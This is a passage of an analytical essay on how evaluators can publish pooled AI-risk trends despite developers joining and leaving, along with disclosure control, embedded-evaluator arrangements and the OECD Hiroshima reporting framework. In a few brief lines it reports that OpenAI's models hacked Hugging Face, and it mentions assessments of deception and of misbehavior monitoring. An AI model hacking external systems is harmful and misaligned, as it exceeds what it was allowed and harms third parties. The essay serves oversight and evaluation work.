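BLS corrects for this in two steps. First, it drops closed businesses from the matched sample instead of recording their employment as zero. In effect, it assumes that their jobs still exist and have grown at the same rate as jobs at the remaining businesses, and it uses these imaginary jobs to stand in for the real ones at new firms. This works because openings and closings roughly offset each other in most months. Second, it forecasts the remaining difference with a statistical model that uses five years of past data.

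The forecasts have been less reliable recently. BLS's *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes "persistent and relatively large" errors since 2020 and warns that sharp changes in trend can cause large errors. From April 2023 to March 2024, new firms, net of closures, added about 256,000 fewer jobs than the model forecast. BLS later lowered its estimate of total employment for March 2024 by 598,000.

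BLS discovered this because once a year it replaces its March estimate with a nearly complete count, mostly from employers' unemployment insurance tax records. It then spreads the correction over the preceding months. The March 2025 correction was −862,000 jobs, or −0.5%, while corrections over the previous ten years averaged 0.2% in size (BLS, *CES Benchmark Announcement*, 2026). The preliminary correction for March 2026 was −79,000 jobs (BLS, *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary*, 2026). The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) found no sign of a lasting change in the pattern of revisions since 1980.

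Neither step transfers well to AI. Openings and closings can reasonably be expected to cancel out among hundreds of thousands of workplaces, but in the invented table, the developer that left had a score of 68 and the three that joined scored between 10 and 14. The evaluator also has no history from which to forecast the next entrant, and no equivalent of the tax records that would reveal a bad forecast. The closest substitute would be to test every frontier developer's public models every few years, including those of developers that don't take part. That would reveal some of what the panel had missed, but not the risks from internal models.

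### Chain drift

A linked series can gradually move away from the result of comparing the first and last rounds directly, a problem called *chain drift*. *Chain Drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a BLS study, illustrates it with two goods whose prices alternate between $1 and $2, so that one doubles whenever the other halves. The average of the two price ratios is (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25, so an index that links these averages shows 25% inflation every period, even though the two goods only swap prices.

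An AI evaluator would make the same error if it averaged developers' percentage changes between rounds and multiplied the results. It can avoid the error by taking the difference or ratio of the group's means instead. If the same developers take part in every round with equal weight, linking the round-to-round changes then gives exactly the same result as comparing the first and last rounds directly.

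Entry and exit can still cause drift in the linked series. Suppose four developers score 40 in round 1, and three of them stay at 40. The fourth skips round 2 and returns in round 3 with a score of 60. It is missing from the matched panels for rounds 1–2 and rounds 2–3, so the linked series shows no change, although the average of all four has risen from 40 to 45. A company could exploit this by skipping a round whenever it expected its score to rise. The evaluator should therefore compare a returning developer with its last available score and add the missed change to the series.

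Drift can be very large when turnover is high. In the grocery data, Fox and colleagues found that a monthly chained index showed prices falling by 16% over eight years, while an index designed to be free of drift showed a rise of 2.5%. For methods that link drift-free indexes over shorter periods, they found that the remaining drift was largest in categories with many new and discontinued products. The BLS study, by contrast, estimated that drift added only 0.11% to the price change in the main US chained index, which uses broad spending categories that don't come and go.

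The drift-free methods compare each month with all the others, but new data then change the figures for earlier months. Statistical agencies avoid revising price indexes because pensions and contracts depend on them. An AI evaluator has less reason to avoid revisions, and with only a few rounds, it can publish the direct comparison beside the linked one. In the invented data, the direct comparison of rounds 1 and 3 gives a rise of 14 points for B, C and D, close to the linked figure of 13.5. If the two figures were far apart, the evaluator would have to find out which company's arrival or absence caused the difference.

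For hours and earnings, which have no yearly full count, BLS limits drift by pulling the linked estimate slightly toward the current sample's average, usually giving the linked estimate 90% of the weight. This would be a bad method to copy. In the invented data, the low scores of E, F and G would affect the trend again, so the second link would start from 50.7 instead of 53 and the total rise would fall from 13.5 to 11.2 points.

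### Noise with five to ten developers

Suppose every score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% margin of error for a matched change is then about ±6.2 points with five developers and ±4.4 with ten. A real rise of 4 points between two rounds would usually go undetected.

In the invented data, the first change is 8 ± 6.9 and the second is 5.5 ± 5.7, so the second could be zero. The linked total, 13.5 ± 7.5, is more clearly above zero. Its margin is smaller than you would expect from the two separate margins because some of the errors cancel. If B's score in round 2 is too high, the first change will be too large and the second too small.

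These margins cover only independent measurement errors. If the evaluator's attacks improve, all the scores rise together, and adding developers won't correct for this. The margins also don't apply to companies outside the panel. BLS can calculate a sampling error because it chooses its respondents at random, but AI developers choose whether to take part.

BLS also reviews every industry series once a year and merges or discontinues those with too few respondents. An AI evaluator that wanted separate trends for open-weight and closed models, or for American and Chinese companies, would soon have only two or three developers in each. It is probably better to publish one trend and state how many developers' figures rose and how many fell. In the second link, all six rose, which would happen about 1.6% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely and independent. This is stronger evidence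 of a rise than the margin of error suggests.

### A minimum table for each round

The table below uses the invented data to show the minimum information readers need to distinguish a change in risk from a change in contributors. Some cells can reveal a single company's score, so an evaluator may have to combine or withhold them.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all contributors | 45.0 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
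| Number of contributors | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Continuing / entrants / leavers | – | 4 / 3 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 1 |
| Within-developer change | – | +8.0 (±6.9) | +5.5 (±5.7) |
| Developers that rose / fell | – | 4 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Linked change since round 1 | 0 | +8.0 (±6.9) | +13.5 (±7.5) |
| Direct matched change since round 1 | – | +8.0 (4 developers) | +14.0 (3 developers) |
| Entrants' mean and highest score | – | 12 and 14 | no entrants |
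| Highest score overall | 60 | 68 | 64 (previous leader absent) |
| Break in series | – | no | no |

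## Publishing the corrected trend without identifying developers

Readers can work out A's score from the minimum table above. The seven developers in round 2 averaged 35.4, a total of 248. The six that stayed averaged 35.5 in round 3 after an average rise of 5.5 points, so they had averaged 30 in round 2, a total of 180. Subtracting 180 from 248 gives A's round 2 score of 68.

> leaver's score = total of all contributors − total of those that continued = 248 − 180 = 68

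Rounding the means to one decimal place doesn't help. If scores are whole numbers, 248 is the only total that gives seven developers a mean of 35.4. Correcting the trend for A's departure therefore reveals the number that the evaluator promised to keep secret, and anyone who knows which company left can match the number to it. The row of highest scores reveals the number even more directly, because it falls from 68 to 64 with a note that the previous leader is absent.

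Entrants' scores are a little harder to work out if several developers join at once. In round 2, outsiders can find only the total for E, F and G by subtraction, which is 36. But E knows that it scored 10, so it can work out that F and G average 13. If the evaluator also publishes the entrants' highest score of 14, as in the minimum table, E can tell that the other two scored 14 and 12, though not which is which. Contributors can therefore learn more from a pooled figure than the public can, and they are also the competitors a developer most wants to hide its results from.

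### The rules that statistical agencies use

Statistical agencies have the same problem whenever they publish totals for an industry with few firms. Their rules are called *disclosure control*, and the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* describes the usual ones.

The simplest safeguard is a minimum number of contributors, often three and sometimes five. Two are too few because each can subtract its own value from the total to find the other's. The transparency index would have failed this test in 2024 if its scores had been anonymous. Only Cohere and Inflection left that year, so either could have worked out the other's score from the average of the two.

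A minimum number of contributors gives little protection if one is much larger than the others. Under a *dominance rule*, an agency withholds a total if the largest one or few contributors account for more than a set share of it. Suppose five developers report 30, 8, 1, 1 and 0 incidents. The largest accounts for 75% of the total of 40, so the evaluator would have to withhold that total if the limit for the largest contributor were 70%. Amazon accounted for about 73% of the AI-related abuse reports in 2025, so that total would also have been withheld under the same limit.

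Under the *p-percent rule*, an agency withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest one's value to within p percent:

> withhold if (total − largest − second largest) < p% × largest

In the same example, the developer with 8 incidents can subtract them from the total of 40 and conclude that the largest contributor had at most 32, which is within 7% of the true figure of 30. If p is 10, the evaluator has to withhold the total because the remaining 2 incidents are fewer than 3, which is 10% of the largest contributor's count.

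Risk scores from 0 to 100 usually pass this test, because one developer's score is unlikely to be far larger than all the others. For E, F and G, the test compares 10 with 1.4, so their total passes. But the rule assumes that each contributor knows only its own score, and AI companies can test each other's released models. If F already knows E's score to within 1 point, it can use the total to work out G's score to within 1 point as well. A stricter version, the *pq rule*, accounts for this knowledge by multiplying the left side by the margin of error in existing estimates. If competitors can already estimate each score to within 10%, the test compares 1.0 with 1.4, and the total for the three entrants fails.

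Withholding a sensitive number doesn't protect it if readers can calculate it from the published ones. Agencies therefore also withhold some harmless figures, a practice called *secondary suppression*. Readers can calculate A's score from the round 2 mean, the round 3 mean and the within-developer change between the two rounds. The evaluator has already published the round 2 mean, so it has to withhold either the round 3 mean or the within-developer change.

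### Why little survives with five to ten developers

An agency that surveys thousands of businesses can withhold a few cells and still publish a detailed table, but an AI evaluator would have to withhold most of the table. If each figure needed at least five contributors, the evaluator could publish only two of the score-based figures in the minimum table: the round 2 mean, and either the round 3 mean or the second within-developer change. Round 1 and the first matched panel have the same four contributors, there are only three entrants, and each highest score comes from a single developer.

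A minimum of three developers per figure would allow the evaluator to publish the round 1 mean, the first within-developer change and the entrants' mean. It would not help with A, because a single departing developer falls below any minimum. In a field this small, most departures will involve one or two companies, so the evaluator will keep having to choose between publishing the pooled mean and publishing its correction.

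Rounding and random noise work better than suppression here, because the subtraction magnifies any imprecision. If the evaluator rounds both means and the change to the nearest 5, outsiders can tell only that A scored at least 18. The two within-developer changes become +10 and +5 instead of +8 and +5.5, but these shifts are small compared with the measurement error in each change, which is about 6 points either way. The evaluator has to round from the start, because if it has already published 35.4 for round 2, outsiders can narrow A's score to between 38 and 98.

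Noise has a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point to each of the three published figures. A reader who works out A's score from them multiplies the first error by seven and the other two by six, so the error in the result has a standard deviation of 11 points and a 95% margin of about ±22. The margin on the trend grows only from ±5.7 to ±6.0. The evaluator should draw the noise once for each figure and reuse it in every reprint, because readers could average out noise that changed each time.

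Neither method can easily hide that A was riskier than the rest. With noise added, an outsider would estimate A's score at about 68, give or take 22, when the other six averaged about 30. If the correction shows that a single departure lowered the pooled figure, readers can infer that the developer that left scored above those that stayed.

### What each way of publishing reveals

The next table shows what readers could work out about A from different statements about the change between rounds 2 and 3. They already know the round 2 mean, and in every row except the last they also know the round 3 mean.

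| What the evaluator publishes | Possible scores for A | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change (+5.5) | 68 | Nothing |
| Change to the nearest 5 (+5) | 50 to 80 | Small changes |
| Direction only ("rose") | 36 or more | The size of the change |
| One leaver, no entrants | 0 to 100 | Whether the others changed |
| Exact change, but no round 3 mean | 0 to 100 | The current level |

The last row seems to offer the best tradeoff. The evaluator withholds the pooled mean, which is misleading in this round anyway, and still publishes the figure that readers need. But it can't simply resume publishing the mean later. If the same six developers take part in round 4, that round's mean and change would let readers work out the round 3 mean, and from that A's score. The evaluator would have to withhold later means too, or round them heavily.

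Publishing only the direction of each change is safer, but it loses a lot of information when there are few developers. The second change is within its margin of error, so a cautious evaluator would have to report "no clear change", and readers would see a rise followed by a plateau. Also publishing the direction since round 1 would correct this, because the linked rise is clearly above zero. Publishing how many developers' figures rose or fell can still reveal individual results. If all six rose and readers know who the six are, they know the direction for each company.

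Publishing a result as a wide band gives some idea of the size of a change, but can hide large differences within the band. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic publicly described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures. The public wording fits a speed-up of 1.1 as well as one of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator should therefore fix its bands before it sees the data, and say when a result lies close to the edge of a band.

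Delaying publication makes a score less sensitive, because A will probably have replaced the model by the time anyone reads about it. But delay is a bigger drawback in AI than in most industries. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's estimate implies that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously did in about two. A trend published a year late would have missed most of that progress. The evaluator could publish the trend's direction immediately and the exact figures later, though delay doesn't protect users of an open-weight model if people are still running it with its old weaknesses.

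The evaluator can also name the contributors without publishing their scores. Readers could then see that A is missing and judge whether the remaining six still represent the frontier, which they couldn't judge from knowing only that one developer had left. Naming A makes a subtraction attack more damaging, so it is best done when the evaluator also withholds the round 3 mean. The extra exposure may be small, since leading companies now announce their evaluators themselves.

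### A reviewer who sees the data

An independent reviewer could also examine every developer's scores and certify the direction of the trend. Readers would not need the underlying numbers, but they would have to trust the reviewer and know whether any developer could change or block the result. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements in late 2026 that show what companies will currently accept.

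On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and share evidence and conclusions instead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance and decides what falls into them.

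METR's first results under close access appeared on November 5. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether METR's own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but publicly disagreed with the company, saying the models might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold already.

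The accompanying assessment of Anthropic's speed of progress comes close to certifying a direction. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from mid-August, conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis. All these figures are above 1, so readers who can't see the evidence still have good grounds to believe that progress sped up, but much weaker grounds to believe that its speed doubled. Anyone who certifies a pooled trend should report the same kind of range.

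OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers' intentions, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

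Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. It has editorial control, subject to OpenAI's right to request redactions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A clause like this could greatly distort a trend. If each developer's score is meant to describe its most capable system, but one developer allows only released models to count, that developer's score could fall between rounds because its most capable model was now one it used only internally.

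The terms were contested even before these announcements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to sign off reports by new ones (Stan, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, 2026). OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports but usually removes secret details.

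Reuters reports that the talks covered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to keep them from carrying secrets to a rival. Such a ban would make it harder to appoint a common reviewer. METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but at OpenAI it will study misbehavior in one large training run and test the company's monitoring, which doesn't produce a score comparable with its Anthropic work. None of the announced arrangements has one reviewer take the same measurement at every developer.

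Evaluators can calculate the trend without anyone seeing all the scores. Each developer from B to G could have its own evaluator, who measures that developer's change and adds it to a running total. B's evaluator picks a random number, say 500, adds B's change of 6 and passes 506 to C's evaluator, who adds C's change, also 6, and passes on 512. After G, the total is 533. B's evaluator subtracts 500 and divides the remaining 33 by six, which gives the within-developer change of 5.5. No evaluator sees another developer's change. However, the evaluators on either side of a developer could work out its change by sharing the totals they sent and received, and somebody still has to check that all six evaluators measured the same thing.

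Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, opposes relying on a reviewer's judgment alone. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of loss of control is too immature for outsiders to accept an overall judgment, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then draw their own conclusions and distinguish careful evaluators from overly friendly ones. She accepts some redaction to protect intellectual property. Her argument is weaker for a certified trend than for a verdict on whether a company is safe, because calculating whether an average rose is mostly arithmetic. But the reviewer still has to judge whether the tests were comparable and which model represents each developer, and those choices can determine the result.

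### Whether anonymity keeps developers contributing

The case for anonymity is that a developer can suffer for giving evaluators access while a more secretive rival doesn't. Anthropic had given METR unusually deep access. METR's findings about Anthropic raised concern in the field about AI that builds more powerful AI, and some people called for new regulation of the practice, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A company deciding whether to contribute could reasonably conclude that it would be safer to refuse, or to take part and be less candid.

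The transparency index, which names every company, offers some support, since the share of contacted companies that agreed to report on themselves fell by more than half in 2025. But the researchers also contacted different companies and made many indicators harder to satisfy, so being named is only one possible reason for the drop. Some companies that refused may not have intended to take part under any conditions.

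Other evidence suggests that developers may keep cooperating when they are named. OpenAI answered a survey from the Future of Life Institute (2025) under its own name and listed the outside groups that had tested its o3 model, though this information was hardly embarrassing. A harder test came in August 2026, when METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models. Cotra thinks a careful reader of it could judge the incident about as well as she can. In November, OpenAI gave METR access to its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, so public exposure clearly did not end the relationship. But OpenAI was under heavy pressure to accept outside scrutiny after the hack, and a smaller company that few people are watching might well have stopped cooperating.

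The companies' stated objection in these talks also concerns trade secrets rather than bad publicity, and a single risk score reveals few trade secrets. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk. Still, protecting trade secrets is a better reason to redact the details of a test than to hide which company's model was tested.

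Naming developers lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised, which no pooled figure allows. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". When the terms appeared in November, critics saw at once that they fell short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In an anonymous report, the same shortfall might have appeared only as a slightly smaller number of contributors, or not at all.

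Naming the contributors but not their scores would keep most of that benefit. In the invented example, readers would know that A had left and could ask it why, but A's score of 68 would stay secret as long as the evaluator withheld the round 3 mean. Some developers might still object, since people tend to assume the worst about a company that leaves. The evaluator can reduce this concern by letting each developer that leaves publish its own reason.

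## Judging a published trend from outside

Most readers of a pooled risk report never see the individual scores, so they can't calculate the within-developer change. They can still work out the range it must lie in, and sometimes that is enough to tell whether risk rose.

### What to look for, in order

A reader should begin with the number of contributors in each round. Without it, an outsider can't tell whether one new contributor could have moved the average by half a point or by ten points. Even so, the number may not reveal turnover, since a drop from seven to six may mean that one developer left, or that three left and two joined.

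Readers also need to know how many developers joined and left, and preferably which ones. If the developers are named, anyone can check whether one that left has since released a stronger model, merged with another contributor or gone out of business.

A reader can then check whether the definitions, tests or reporting rules changed between rounds. California's incident count, for instance, could jump because legislators broaden what developers must report. If there was an important change and the evaluator didn't apply both the old and new versions to the same round, the figures aren't comparable and the difference between them isn't worth analyzing.

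The choice of statistic determines which errors are possible. Weak newcomers lower a mean or a share but not a maximum, while a best-so-far line like those in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* can go flat because the leading developer has stopped taking part. It also helps to check that the headline figure is the same kind of statistic as last time. An evaluator may have good reasons for replacing a mean with a maximum, but the two are not comparable.

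A matched comparison removes much of the remaining doubt if it covers enough of the developers. A change measured at three of ten developers is weak evidence about the other seven.

Finally, readers can check whether the evaluator's rules require it to disclose when a developer leaves the pool. If they do, a report that mentions no departures is good evidence that no developer left. If they don't, the omission is no evidence either way.

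### Putting limits on the hidden trend

If a report gives no matched comparison, a reader can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the within-developer change. The idea comes from *partial identification*, in which the data narrow an unknown quantity to a range instead of a single value. The economist Charles Manski applies it to surveys that some people don't answer in *Credible Interval Estimates for Official Statistics with Survey Nonresponse*. Statistical agencies have established methods for reporting sampling error, but no agreed way to measure the error from missing answers. Manski calculates ranges that require no assumptions about those answers.

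Suppose 80% of households answer a survey and 60% of those own a car. If none of the silent households owns one, the true share is 48%. If all of them do, it is 68%. For an average, the rule is:

> true mean = share observed × their mean + share missing × the missing mean

In the invented table of seven developers, A is missing in round 3 and the other six average 35.5. A's score must be between 0 and 100, so the mean of all seven is between 30.4 and 44.7. The published round 2 mean was 35.4, so the industry's average could have fallen by up to about 5 points or risen by up to about 9.

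The same reasoning gives limits for the within-developer change. Here the unknown is the leaver's score in the earlier round. When one developer leaves and none joins, the relation is:

> within-developer change = change in published mean + (leaver's score − earlier mean) ÷ number that stayed

The published mean rose by only 0.1 between rounds 2 and 3, but the scores of the other six developers could have fallen or risen substantially. Their average must have fallen by 5.8 points if the developer that left had scored 0, or risen by 10.8 points if it had scored 100.

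The range is wider between rounds 1 and 2, when three developers joined and none left. The seven scores in round 2 add up to 248, but the reader doesn't know how much of that came from the four continuing developers. Their mean could be anything from 0, if the entrants account for the whole total, to 62, if the entrants all scored 0. Their mean was 45 in round 1, so the within-developer change lies between −45 and +17.

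One more published fact can narrow these ranges a lot.

| What the reader also knows | Rounds 1 to 2 | Rounds 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | −45 to +17 | −5.8 to +10.8 |
| The highest score in round 2 was 68 | −34 to +17 | −5.8 to +5.5 |
| No entrant scored above 20 | +2 to +17 | no entrants |
| The entrants' highest score was 14 | +6.5 to +13.5 | no entrants |
| The leaver had scored above the mean | no leavers | +0.1 to +10.8 |

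The overall highest score helps only moderately, but a rough statement about the entrants or the leaver is enough to show that the continuing developers' scores rose. An evaluator could make such a statement without publishing anyone's exact score. In the first pair of rounds, the continuing developers' scores must have risen if the entrants averaged less than 22.7. A reader who knows that the entrants are young companies with weak models may find an average that low plausible, even if the report doesn't confirm it.

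Turnover makes the limits nearly useless. If the number of contributors fell from seven to six because three left and two joined, the change among the four that stayed could be anywhere from about −59 to +53. Random error in the tests would widen all these ranges.

Manski also explores the middle ground between making no assumptions and the usual practice of treating missing answers as random, at least among similar respondents. Many readers make such an assumption without noticing. They assume that the leaver was average if they take the flat mean in round 3 as the trend, and that the entrants were as risky as the existing developers if they take the 9.6-point fall in round 2 at face value. *Inference with imputed data* warns that there is "no panacea for missing data", because what anyone can learn depends on which assumptions are credible in each case. The assumption that AI developers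 leave at random is seldom credible.

### Why developers leave

The demographers Vaupel and Yashin (1985) described in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* how a group's risk can follow a very different pattern from the risk to any individual when the members at highest risk tend to die or leave first. One of their examples, recounted by Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, is the rate at which former prisoners return to prison, which declines over time. This decline can occur even if nobody changes, though it could suggest that people become less likely to commit crimes as they get older.

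Suppose a prison releases 1,000 people. Half will never commit another crime, and each of the others has a 40% chance of returning to prison in any year. In the first year, 200 people return, or 20%. That leaves 500 people who won't reoffend and 300 who might, so 120 of the remaining 800 return in the second year, or 15%. In the third year the rate is about 11%. The group appears to be reforming, although each person's risk has stayed the same.

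A pooled AI risk figure would improve in the same way if the riskiest developer dropped out after every round. A matched comparison corrects for this if developers leave because their scores are already high. In the prison example, it would show no change among those who remained. It fails if developers leave because their scores are about to rise, since the data then omit the largest increases.

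If A left because its score was about to jump from 68 to 90, for example, both the matched comparison and the published mean would make the industry look safer than it is. The matched comparison gives an average rise of 5.5 points, but the rise across all seven developers would have been 7.9. The published mean is further off, at 35.5 instead of 43.3.

A developer may also leave because it is ahead and doesn't want rivals to learn what its models can do. This mainly distorts capability figures, which then understate how far the frontier has moved and make the risk look lower. If the leader also has unusually strong safeguards, its departure makes the industry's average safeguards look weaker, which makes the risk look higher.

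Other developers leave because they have stopped competing. Suppose A had stayed and reached 74, while G had stopped building new models and remained at 14. The round 3 mean would be 40.3 with G in the data and 44.7 without it, and leaving G out would raise the matched change from +4.9 to +5.7. This time the departure makes the trend look worse. Leaving G out is arguably right for a reader who cares only about the frontier, but G's old models could still be dangerous if people keep using them.

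The reason a developer left helps determine which part of the calculated range is plausible. If the developer that left after round 2 did so because of bad results, it probably scored above the mean, which puts the change among the others between +0.1 and +10.8. If it left because it had fallen far behind, and it scored below the mean, the change lies between −5.8 and +0.1. Public evidence can help distinguish these cases. A company that stops contributing but keeps releasing leading models is clearly still competing.

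A company that refuses one assessment may still accept other scrutiny. Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index, but its submission to the Hiroshima reporting framework that year was 60 pages long, the longest of the 24 that *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed. AI21 Labs submitted its own report to the index and scored well, but hadn't returned to the Hiroshima framework by the end of November 2026. The two assessments have different requirements, since companies describe themselves in the framework and receive no scores.

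### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary framework in which organizations report how they follow the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries started in 2023. The code asks developers of advanced AI to take eleven kinds of action, including identifying and reducing risks. The OECD publishes each report under the organization's name, then combines the answers in its own analyses. Readers can therefore check the pooled statements against the individual reports in a way that anonymous reporting wouldn't allow.

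Even the number of contributors takes some work to establish. The abstract of OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the analysis of the first round, lists 20 organizations. Two later OECD pages, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* and *Inside AI risk management*, state that the same analysis covered 25 reports. The correct number is 20, because the analysis came out in September 2025 and the OECD list of submissions dates five of that year's 25 reports to between October and December.

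On October 2, 2026, the OECD published 31 reports for the second round. The total had risen by about a quarter, but the list of names had changed by much more than that.

| | Compared with all 25 reports from 2025 | Compared with the 20 that the OECD analyzed |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations in both rounds | 16 | 14 |
| Only in the earlier round | 9 | 6 |
| Only in the later round | 15 | 17 |

More than half of the 31 organizations were therefore not in the first analysis. Matching organizations across the two years takes some care, because OpenAI is listed as "OpenAI" in 2025 and "OpenAI Opco, LLC" in 2026, and Anthropic and Infosys changed their listed names in similar ways.

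The nine that didn't return include Amazon, SoftBank, AI21 Labs and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Some may be late. Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, ABEJA and KYP.ai were among more than 50 organizations that had pledged to use the new version of the framework, according to OECD (2026). None of these five had a new report on the list at the end of November. TELUS Digital is also missing, but its parent company, TELUS, reported in both years and may now cover it.

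The questions changed too. The first version of the framework asked for open-ended answers, which Bogen and colleagues found hard to compare. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. The OECD revised the framework in 2026, and several questions now combine checkboxes with written descriptions. An organization that had a practice in 2025 but didn't think to mention it may now tick the box. That would raise the number reporting the practice even though the organization hadn't changed what it does, so the series should have a marked break between the two rounds.

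The statistics are mostly counts of organizations. OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organizations build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Of those 26, 20 (77%, or 65% of all 31) described specific practices for identifying the risks from agents. Each organization counts once, so Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has the same weight as OpenAI.

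These counts are a useful starting point for a future trend, but new arrivals could change them considerably. Four more organizations had reports on the list by late November. Even if the first 31 organizations change nothing, the share that uses agents will fall from 84% to 74% if none of the four does, or rise to 86% if all four do.

The list gives names and dates, so readers can see which organizations have left, but not why. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organizations to report at least every 12 months. The OECD may delist one that doesn't, but the organization doesn't have to explain its absence publicly. The OECD checks that an organization has answered every question, but not whether the answers are true, so even a matched comparison would measure changes in what organizations claim.

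### Which trends the lists support

The OECD described trends after the first round of reports. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting* stated that "Investment in AI safety is growing" and that governance efforts "are expanding", and its press release (OECD, 2025) said organizations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks. One round can support such claims only if the organizations describe what they did before. Some may have done so, but Bogen and colleagues found that most didn't clearly separate existing practices from those they were planning or piloting. They also found few numbers to back up the descriptions.

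The lists support the claim that more organizations published reports in 2026 than in 2025, but they also show that the mix of countries changed. None of the 25 reports from 2025 came from France, compared with nine of the 31 in October 2026, while Japan's total fell from nine to seven. The OECD launched the revised framework in Paris during France's presidency of the G7, which probably helped to recruit the French organizations.

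Alipourfard and colleagues prove that aggregation can reverse a trend only if the mix of groups changes along the trend and the groups differ in what is being measured. Both conditions probably hold here. Bogen and colleagues found that smaller developers often wrote little about their governance structures, and the OECD designed the new version partly to attract small and medium-sized companies. If many of the newcomers are small, the share reporting board oversight of AI could fall even if no returning organization had weakened its oversight. The tick boxes could raise the same share. A reader who saw only the two percentages couldn't separate these effects.

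Suppose the first analysis had found a practice at 10 of 20 organizations and the next found it at 20 of 31. The share would rise from 50% to about 65%. Among the 14 organizations in both sets, between 4 and 10 could have reported the practice the first time, and between 3 and 14 the second time. The number reporting it among those 14 could therefore have fallen by as many as 7 or risen by as many as 10. A reader can find the actual change by checking the 14 organizations' reports from both years.

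Such a comparison would support a claim about what those organizations report, provided the questions were similar enough. It would be less informative about frontier developers. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google reported in both years, but Meta and xAI appear in neither, and Mistral had pledged to report but was not on the list by the end of November. With only four or five leading developers, a reader can compare their reports directly instead of relying on a percentage that mixes them with consultancies and a school.

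The OECD's next analytical report will use submissions received by January 15, 2027. For each practice, it should give the number of returning organizations that reported it in each round and count newcomers separately. It should also identify the questions whose wording or format changed, and compare the new submissions with all 25 from 2025, not only the 20 that the OECD analyzed. Otherwise Hitachi and Infosys, which submitted late that year, would look like newcomers, as would Amazon if it submits by the deadline.
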